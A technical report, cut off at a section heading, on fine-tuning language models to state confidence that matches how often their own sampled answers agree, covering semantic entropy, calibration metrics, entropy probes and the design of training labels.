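# Training Language Models to State Confidence Based on the Consistency of Their Own Answers

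## What does it mean to train a model to report its own consistency?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each prediction involves some chance, so the model can give different answers to the same question, and the answers vary more on some questions than on others. Researchers ask a model each question many times, count how often its answers agree, and then train it to state a matching level of confidence in a single reply.

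Suppose someone asks a model one factual question ten times. Six replies give answer A, three give B and one gives C. Asked how confident it is in A, the model replies "95%". The training would move that reply to something near 60%. (Only "near", because some researchers use the 60% itself as the label and others first adjust it to how often such answers turn out to be right.)

### Sampling, temperature and fine-tuning

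A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these, one factor for each of its $L$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal a model has by construction. Someone has to elicit or interpret any other signal, such as a percentage in the reply.

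A model defines a probability distribution over answers, and sampling means drawing from it. An answer's agreement rate is the share of draws that mean the same thing as that answer. In the example, A has an agreement rate of 0.6, which makes it the modal (most frequent) answer. Researchers group replies by meaning before they count, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Some then summarize the spread across groups in one number, called the semantic entropy.

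How much the draws vary depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If A, B and C were single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the probability of A would be 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and 0.47 at temperature 2. At a temperature close to zero, A would come out every time. An agreement rate therefore means little without the temperature that produced it. The effect can be large in practice. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied a chat model trained on human feedback whose answer probabilities were far from its actual accuracy. Raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly corrected the mismatch on three tests.

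Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. Each step adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired output more probable. Here the input is the question and the desired output is something like "A, 60% confident". After training, the model produces "60%" the same way it produces any other token, from whatever features of the question and answer the training has tied to that number, rather than by drawing ten hidden samples and counting them.

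### Three numbers for one answer

We have an agreement rate of 0.6 and a stated confidence of 0.95, but the ten samples don't tell us the chance that A is right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so to give that chance a meaning, a researcher has to collect many questions on which the most common answer had an agreement rate of about 0.6 and check those answers against a key. The share that are correct might be 45% or 75%. It need not be 60%, because agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples.

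A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and faithful if its stated confidence matches its agreement rate, whether or not the answer is correct. If 75% of the answers with an agreement rate of 0.6 are correct, a model that states 60% on them is faithful but underconfident, and one that states 75% is calibrated but overstates its consistency. The 95% that the untrained model states is neither faithful nor calibrated.

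Models that haven't been trained to report their consistency don't do it very faithfully. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence on classification tasks and compared the ratings with the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. The agreement rate estimates much the same probability from repeated samples. Across individual questions, the correlation between rating and probability averaged only 0.135. Much of the reason seems to be that the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so they vary too little to track the probabilities.

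### Scoring a stated confidence

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level $p$, a share $p$ of the answers it gives at that confidence are correct. To measure how far a real model falls short, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the $N$ answers fall into each bin $B_m$:

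$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the probability that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

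Three imaginary models show why one score is not enough. Each answers the same twenty questions and gets the same fourteen right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 70% on all twenty | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 90% on ten (nine right), 50% on ten (five right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Inflated | 99% and 90% on the same two groups | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

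The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. The inflated model separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the sorting model, but its percentages are too high to take literally. Of the three scores, only the Brier score penalizes both faults, but it combines them into one number, so you can't tell from a poor score which fault caused it.

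Real models come close to both extremes. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 work through grade-school math problems step by step. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. This gave it a low ECE of 0.064, but its stated confidence provided no information about which answers were wrong.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the opposite pattern, useful ranking with very poor calibration, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every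 problem. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and the forecasts were about future attempts, not confidence in answers already given.

### Early work, 2022–2023

The idea of fine-tuning a model to state its confidence goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on arithmetic. They labelled each training example with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if GPT-3 got 30% of some kind of subtraction right, every example of that kind was labelled 30%. They admitted this was crude, because "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label just because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

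Lin and colleagues trained a model on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several valid answers, its mean squared error (the Brier score, as a percentage) was 22.0, against 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division it was 15.5, no better than the constant guess at 15.3. They also noted that a well-calibrated model could still show a kind of dishonesty, because it could score well by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

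Kadavath and colleagues introduced repeated sampling, drawing 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and checking them against an answer key. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The labels thus recorded the share of correct samples, which can't be computed without an answer key, unlike the rate at which the samples agree. The model gave its prediction through an added numerical output. They had also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they left the idea for later work.

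Two later studies asked models for their confidence without training them, and their results at first seem to conflict. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia questions than its agreement rate over ten samples, with an ECE of 0.068 against 0.140. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 but found that sampling worked better. Agreement among five samples reached an average AUROC of 0.73 over five datasets, against 0.56 for the confidence stated in a single reply.

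The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tian's group had the clearest gains in calibration, on factual questions, while the large improvement in Xiong's study was in discrimination and varied widely by task. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on grade-school math but only from 0.60 to 0.61 on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. Agreement can apparently be an excellent guide to which answers are wrong, at least when the model has to work something out, even if it can't be used directly as a probability.

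### How untrained confidence fares now

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, and their stated confidence has improved too, though less evenly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models mostly from 2024 and 2025, found that the models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence was concentrated in hard tasks. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was under 10%. On easy tests, most of the models were underconfident, a pattern psychologists have long documented in people.

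Calibration varies widely among newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 98% stated confidence and 82% accuracy, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents predicted their own test scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, while the later Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

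ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions. The best Brier score was 0.103, and five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and honestly stating 25%. So overconfidence is no longer universal at the frontier. It remains close to universal in small models: according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when someone simply asks for a percentage.

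Part of the cause is instruction tuning, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this stage. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while the ECE of the answer probabilities rose by about 13.

They also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed a model an answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked for its confidence each time. On average, the model gave the same answer about 18 points more confidence when it appeared as its own, so the increase wasn't based on evidence about the answer.

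### Why not just sample every time?

If agreement is informative, an alternative to this training is to draw several answers to every question and show the user how many agree. But Xiong and colleagues note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, so drawing ten answers to every question takes roughly ten times the computation for as long as the system is in use. Unless the product includes this counting, users see only the text of one reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from this that people rely on stated confidence and hedging. Developers publish little that would help people judge that confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

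A model trained to report its own consistency can state its confidence in a single reply, because repeated sampling is needed only to prepare the training data. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled each training question repeatedly, found the most common answer, and derived a confidence label from the share of samples that agreed with it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give the answer and the confidence together. Before fine-tuning, the models' stated confidence had clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

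Each of these training examples uses the model's own most common answer, whether or not it is correct. In the ten-sample example, the model would learn to reply "A" with a confidence near 60% even if the correct answer were B. Accuracy therefore stayed about the same in the experiments, and any improvement had to come from the stated confidence.

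## How is agreement among a model's answers measured?

Steyvers and colleagues labeled each training question with a confidence based on how many sampled answers agreed. To measure agreement, a researcher samples several answers to the question, groups those that mean the same thing, counts the answers in each group, and turns the counts into a score. The details of these steps matter because the model is trained on the score, including any errors in it.

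### Drawing the samples

Researchers usually sample ten answers per question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten at temperature 1 and one more at temperature 0.1. They treated the low-temperature answer as the model's best reply and marked that one right or wrong.

Temperature affects both how much a model's answers agree and how useful that agreement is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that disagreement among samples predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. However, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and found no significant difference in their results.

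### Deciding which answers mean the same

In mathematics, an exact match is often enough. Zollo and colleagues told models to put the final answer in a box and compared the contents character by character. This method takes little computation, but it would count "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers.

Free-text answers need to be compared by meaning, not by shared words. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) found that word-overlap measures were relatively uninformative, while checks based on paraphrase or entailment came closest to human judgments of consistency. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It's Paris" entails "it's a city in France", but not the other way round, so Kuhn and colleagues treated two answers as the same only if each entailed the other.

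The researchers automated the check with a version of DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, that labels a pair of statements as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The question goes in front of each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own. An algorithm then goes through the samples one at a time, adding each answer to an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starting a new group. Ten samples need at most 45 comparisons. The classifier was tested against 300 outputs that the researchers labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, whose questions refer to a supplied passage.

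Farquhar and colleagues instead used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, as the judge, giving it the question and two answers and asking whether the first entails the second. Its judgments agreed well with human raters', but two-way entailment can still separate answers that most people would accept as the same. For example, Llama 2 sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the date, so the answers went into separate groups and the model looked uncertain. A label computed from those groups would have trained the model to express doubt about a correct answer.

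Such mistakes may not matter much overall when answers are short. Zollo and colleagues tried string matching instead of entailment on their question-answering tasks, and this again had no significant effect on the results.

Agreement is harder to measure for long answers, because two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help much, since one attempt may describe the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers measured agreement among those answers and the original claim.

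All-or-nothing grouping becomes less effective even on longer one-sentence answers, which are far shorter than biographies, according to *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), because it ignores how close the groups are to each other and how much the answers within a group vary. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) found that agreement typically worked better than a model's evaluation of its own answer on factual questions, and suggested that what counts as agreement is less clear on open-ended ones.

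### Turning the groups into a score

Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the sampled answers, and write $a_i \equiv a$ when two answers belong to the same group. The frequency of one particular answer $a$ is

$$f(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \equiv a]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The modal answer's share is the largest of these frequencies:

$$f_{\text{modal}} = \max_a f(a)$$

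*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this share as the most common way to derive confidence from repeated samples.

The classifier's "contradiction" label allows a different score. A simple contradiction rate is the share of all pairs of samples that contradict each other:

$$C = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ contradicts } a_j]$$

It is more forgiving of answers that differ only in detail, since "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other.

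Semantic entropy uses the shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of all $K$ groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if every sample falls into one group. It reaches its maximum of $\ln N$ if no two of the $N$ samples match, which is 2.30 nats for ten samples.

In the earlier example, six samples gave A, three gave B and one gave C:

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

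Now suppose that six samples still give A, but the other four give B, C, D and E. The modal share doesn't change, but the entropy rises:

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.23$$

The table compares the two splits, assuming that answers from different groups always contradict each other.

| Score | Split 6–3–1 | Split 6–1–1–1–1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modal answer's share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
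| Frequency of answer B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Contradiction rate | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 1.23 |

In the 6–3–1 split, A has one strong alternative. In the other split, the remaining answers are spread over many alternatives, none of them common. The modal share is the same in both splits, but the entropy differs.

Entropy describes the whole question rather than any one answer. If the model's single reply is B, the entropy is still 0.90, though only three in ten samples support B. The frequency of the stated answer is the most natural of these scores for labelling a stated confidence, because it describes that answer and already lies between 0 and 1. It equals the modal share when the training example uses the modal answer, as Steyvers and colleagues' examples did.

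Kuhn and colleagues originally weighted the groups by the model's probabilities instead of counting samples. In their illustration, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 after merging the two that mean Paris. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting samples performed about as well, and it also works on models that return text without probabilities.

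### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy separated the largest model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.9 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

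Farquhar and colleagues extended this in *Nature* to six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, covering trivia, biology, general knowledge, web searches and grade-school arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, with worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations to predict correctness averaged 0.687.

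Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug may name one mutation on some attempts and a different one on others. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out.

Later results are more mixed. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used semantic entropy to detect false answers from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA but only 0.53, barely above chance, for Qwen2.5 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. For Qwen2.5 on PopQA, the amount of hedging in the answers' wording detected false answers much better, with an AUROC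 of 0.76. Ji and colleagues also note that a model that replies "I don't know" every time gets a low entropy, so refusals can look like confident answers unless someone separates them out.

Semantic entropy did better on grade-school math in an October 2026 study. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used it to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one, and it identified the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. They had seen a similarly strong result on synthetic arithmetic, but a rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, without running any model, matched semantic entropy almost exactly. On the grade-school problems, entropy clearly beat an estimate of difficulty based on the number of steps in the reference solution. Few studies make such comparisons, but a high AUROC alone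 doesn't show that agreement adds anything to what the question already reveals.

Estimates of semantic entropy also tend to be too low when there are few samples. Rare answers often don't turn up among ten samples, so the model's answers look less varied than they are. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared ten-sample estimates with a reference value from 100 samples, for five models and four question sets, and found that the usual ten-sample estimate was too low on average.

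Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $k$ meanings appear among $n$ samples and $f_1$ of them appear only once, a simple estimate of the total number of meanings is

$$\hat{K} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

The 6–3–1 split has one meaning that appears only once, so the estimate is $3 \times 10 / 9 \approx 3.3$, hardly more than the three observed. For the 6–1–1–1–1 split, it is $5 \times 10 / 6 \approx 8.3$, which suggests that the model has several more answers not yet sampled. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a graded count based on entailment probabilities. They used the result to correct the entropy estimate, which reduced its mean squared error on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 1.6–2.0 (depending on the model) to 0.7–0.8.

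They then ranked the methods by how well they flagged wrong answers. The top three were two estimates of the number of meanings and a more complex method based on degrees of similarity, and all three beat semantic entropy. So entropy is no longer the best way to use ten samples, at least on models of up to 12 billion parameters, but two of the three methods that beat it are better counts of the same groups of answers.

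### Predicting the score from activations

Sampling ten times takes a lot of computation, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) asked in *Semantic Entropy Probes* whether the model's activations during a single reply already contain the information that repeated sampling provides. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts something from them.

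To train their probes, Kossen and colleagues generated one ordinary answer per question and saved the activations at one token and layer. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy of those answers. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimized variation within the groups, and fitted a logistic regression to predict each question's group from the saved activations. This training requires no answer key. Once trained, a probe needs only one answer. Probes also worked, slightly less well, on activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

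The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the best scores are less impressive than they look because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few distinct answers, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the question type.

In another test, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages. Because the questions themselves were the same, the probe must have picked up more than the question type.

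Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with ones trained directly on whether answers were correct. On familiar tasks the two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well. On unfamiliar tasks the entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. The entropy probes still did worse than entropy computed from samples. Ji and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.1, where a probe scored 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on a set of web questions, while sampled entropy scored 0.79 and 0.65. On PopQA the two scored nearly the same. Both methods are still used as baselines, for example in *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents.

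The probe results are encouraging for the training this report describes, because a single reply's activations evidently contain some information about how much other replies would vary. A model could therefore, in principle, learn to put that information into words.

### Ten samples are a noisy measurement

Suppose that a model would give answer A 60% of the time if someone sampled it forever. The share of A in $N$ samples then has a standard error of

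$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{N}}$$

which is about 0.15 for ten samples and 0.05 for 100. About one time in three, ten samples would contain A at most four times or at least eight times. Two questions with the same true rate could easily get labels of 40% and 80%.

The modal share also tends to overstate agreement, because the researcher picks the winning answer after seeing the samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, each has a true rate of 0.5, but one will usually come out ahead by luck in ten samples, and the larger share averages 0.62. Choosing the answer first and then comparing it with fresh samples avoids this bias.

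More samples would reduce the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. This takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of training questions and reasoning models may write pages before each answer.

### Two answers per question

Zollo and colleagues showed that precise measurements of each question are unnecessary if the goal is to learn a general rule. They draw one answer $a$ to a question $x$, called the anchor, and then a second, independent answer, called the probe (no relation to the classifiers above). They record $B = 1$ if the two match and $B = 0$ if they don't. Let $s(x, a)$ be the true rate at which new answers match the anchor. Then

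$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid x, a] = s(x, a)$$

So $B$ is an unbiased observation of the agreement rate, though a very crude one. If the true rate is 0.6, the observation is always off by 0.4 or 0.6. Over many questions, however, these errors cancel out. If $U$ is any score computed from the anchor reply alone, and $S$ is the true agreement rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

Among questions with the same score, the share of matching answer pairs estimates the average agreement rate. Suppose 200 questions have scores close to 0.7 and the two answers match on 130 of them. The average agreement rate for such questions is about 65%, with a standard error of 3 points. A new reply with that score would get a confidence of 65% without anyone having to sample a second answer.

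The score can be a quantity the model already produces, such as the average probability of the tokens it wrote, or the output of a logistic regression trained on the reply's activations to predict whether a second answer will match. Isotonic regression, fitted on a separate set of questions, then converts the score to a confidence. It fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If a score has a lower matching rate than the next lower score, the procedure merges the two and assigns both their pooled rate.

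The experiments covered nine reasoning models: five from the Qwen3 family, two from Nvidia's Nemotron family and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's outputs. All nine took two math tests. Only six also took three question-answering tests, because the other three models didn't format their answers reliably. This gave 36 combinations of model and test. Each test had 1,000 questions, 400 for fitting and 600 for evaluation, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives these averages, all measured against correctness.

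| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Confidence stated on request | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Two-answer method on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Two-answer method with a learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method, trained on an answer key | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

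The two-answer method had less than half the calibration error of the token probabilities. It required no answer key and only a single reply at the time of use. It also did far better than the models' stated confidence, even though Zollo and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts for eliciting it. Results were nearly the same when they replaced the models' own activations with those of an unrelated small model, Gemma 3 4B, that read the question and the reply.

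The ranking of answers improved much less. With the learned score, the AUROC was 0.685, or 0.708 with five answers per training question, compared with 0.836 for agreement with 100 samples. Pooling averages the agreement rates of questions with similar scores, so it can't recover differences between questions that the score misses. If the score were useless, every answer would get the same average confidence, as with the constant model in the earlier table.

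The separate conversion step also accounts for some of the improvement in calibration. With 800 sampled replies in total, the two-answer method was better calibrated than regressions trained to predict each question's measured agreement rate, which used up to 8,000 replies. But those regressions had no conversion step, and when Zollo and colleagues removed that step from their own method, its calibration error roughly doubled. In a fairer test, where both approaches had the same conversion step, learning from individual matches still ranked answers significantly better with ten or fewer samples per question.

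If new questions come from the same source as those used for fitting, the average gap between the reported confidence and the true agreement rate at that confidence has a mathematical upper bound. This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of questions used in the conversion step. Halving the bound therefore takes at least 64 times as many questions, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't tight at the sample sizes they used.

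The guarantee also says nothing about whether the answers are right. If $C$ is the reported confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

More data shrinks the first term on the right, which measures how far the confidence is from agreement. More sampling does not reduce the last term, which is the gap between agreement and correctness. This gap varied a lot by task. With 100 samples per question, which leaves little noise, agreement had a calibration error of 0.144 on the question-answering tests and 0.037 on the math tests.

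## How is a measured agreement rate turned into training?

Fine-tuning requires written replies, so a researcher has to turn each agreement rate into a reply by deciding which sampled answer to include, how to phrase the confidence, and which parts of the reply the model should learn from. A poor choice can ruin the training even if the measured rates are accurate.

### From questions to a trained model

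Most published methods follow roughly the same algorithm:

1. Collect questions, usually thousands of them, and set some aside for testing.
2. Sample $N$ answers to each remaining question, using the same model that will go through the training. Another model would be inconsistent on different questions.
3. Group the answers by meaning and compute each answer's frequency $f(a)$.
4. Optionally, check the answers against a key and replace each frequency with the accuracy of answers that have that frequency.
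5. Choose which answers to keep.
6. Write each kept answer and its confidence as one reply.
7. Fine-tune the model on the questions and replies.
8. Ask the trained model each test question once and compare its stated confidence with the outcome.

In the earlier example, six of the ten samples gave answer A, three gave B and one gave C. The training examples made from these samples depend on the rule for choosing answers and, under some rules, on which answer is correct.

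| Rule | Examples if A is correct | Examples if B is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modal answer, with its agreement rate | "A, 60%" | "A, 60%" |
| Every sample, with its agreement rate | "A, 60%" six times, "B, 30%" three times, "C, 10%" once | The same ten |
| Correct answers only, with their agreement rate | "A, 60%" | "B, 30%" |
| Modal answer with its agreement rate, but only if it is correct | "A, 60%" | None |
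| Modal answer, with the share of correct samples | "A, 60%" | "A, 30%" |

Only the top two rules work without an answer key. Steyvers and colleagues used the first of them.

The choice of which samples to train on also affects what the model answers. Fine-tuning pushes the model's replies towards the distribution of replies in the training data. If the data include every sample, that distribution is roughly the model's own, so its answers shouldn't change much. If the data include only modal answers, the model learns to give its most common answer every time. It might then state 60% confidence in an answer it now gives in ten out of ten samples, because the 60% was measured before training. If the data include only correct answers, the model learns to give the correct answer even where it usually gave another, as in ordinary training on an answer key, but with a confidence attached.

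The rules also produce different numbers of low labels. The most common answer to a yes-or-no question always has an agreement rate of at least 50%, so the top rule never produces a lower label for these questions. Including every sample produces many low labels, but it also trains the model on answers that are probably wrong.

### Wording and placing the confidence

Some researchers write the confidence as a percentage, others as a score from 1 to 10 or a phrase. Lin and colleagues had already taught GPT-3 both "90% confidence" and "high confidence". A fine scale is of little use if the measurements are noisy. With ten samples, the difference between labels of 60% and 70% is often due to chance, so using five bins of 20 points each loses little information.

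Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, argue for expressing confidence in words because people find them more intuitive than percentages and they fit naturally into a sentence. They based their confidence labels on self-evaluation rather than agreement. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 models whether each of the models' own answers was true or false, took the probability of "true", and corrected it using questions with known answers. Like an agreement rate, this probability had to be turned into words, and they did this with a scale based on a survey of how people interpret probability words.

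On that scale, 87–99% becomes "almost certain" or "highly likely", 40–62% becomes "chances are about even", and 18–39% becomes "unlikely" or "I doubt". In the example, A at 60% would get "chances are about even", B at 30% "unlikely", and C at 10% "highly unlikely". To score the trained models, Chaudhry and colleagues converted each phrase back to the midpoint of its range. A's 60% would become 51%, so using phrases instead of numbers can by itself introduce an error of several points.

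They also tested putting the phrase before, inside and after the answer. Putting it after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. Their explanation is that a phrase written after the answer can't influence which answer the model gives. If the model started with "30%", it would become more likely to continue with B, the answer paired with that number in its training. Putting the answer first also lets the confidence depend on the answer given, which matters because A and B should get different numbers.

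### Which tokens carry the loss

Fine-tuning reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired reply. For a question $x$ and a reply with tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The weight $w_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. If every token of "A, 60%" has a weight of 1, the model learns both to answer A and to follow it with 60%. If only the tokens of "60%" have a weight of 1, the model learns to state 60% after answering A, but the training doesn't directly make A more likely.

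In an experiment with the open model Qwen3-8B, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the loss to the stated confidence in every response, but to the reasoning and answer only when the response was correct. The model could learn low confidence from its mistakes without being trained to repeat them.

Another weakness of the standard loss is that it treats confidence labels as unrelated strings. If the label is 95%, replying "90%" is no better than "5%". Suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and 60% of them have the label 95% while the rest have the label 5%. The loss is lowest when the model gives "95%" a probability of 0.6 and "5%" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of zero, it would then state 95% for all of them, although their average label is 59%. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids this by using a version of the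 Brier score computed over the confidence tokens as the loss. The expected loss is lowest when the model reports its true chance of being right, and the method needs no confidence labels prepared in advance.

### A worked pipeline: Uncertainty Distillation

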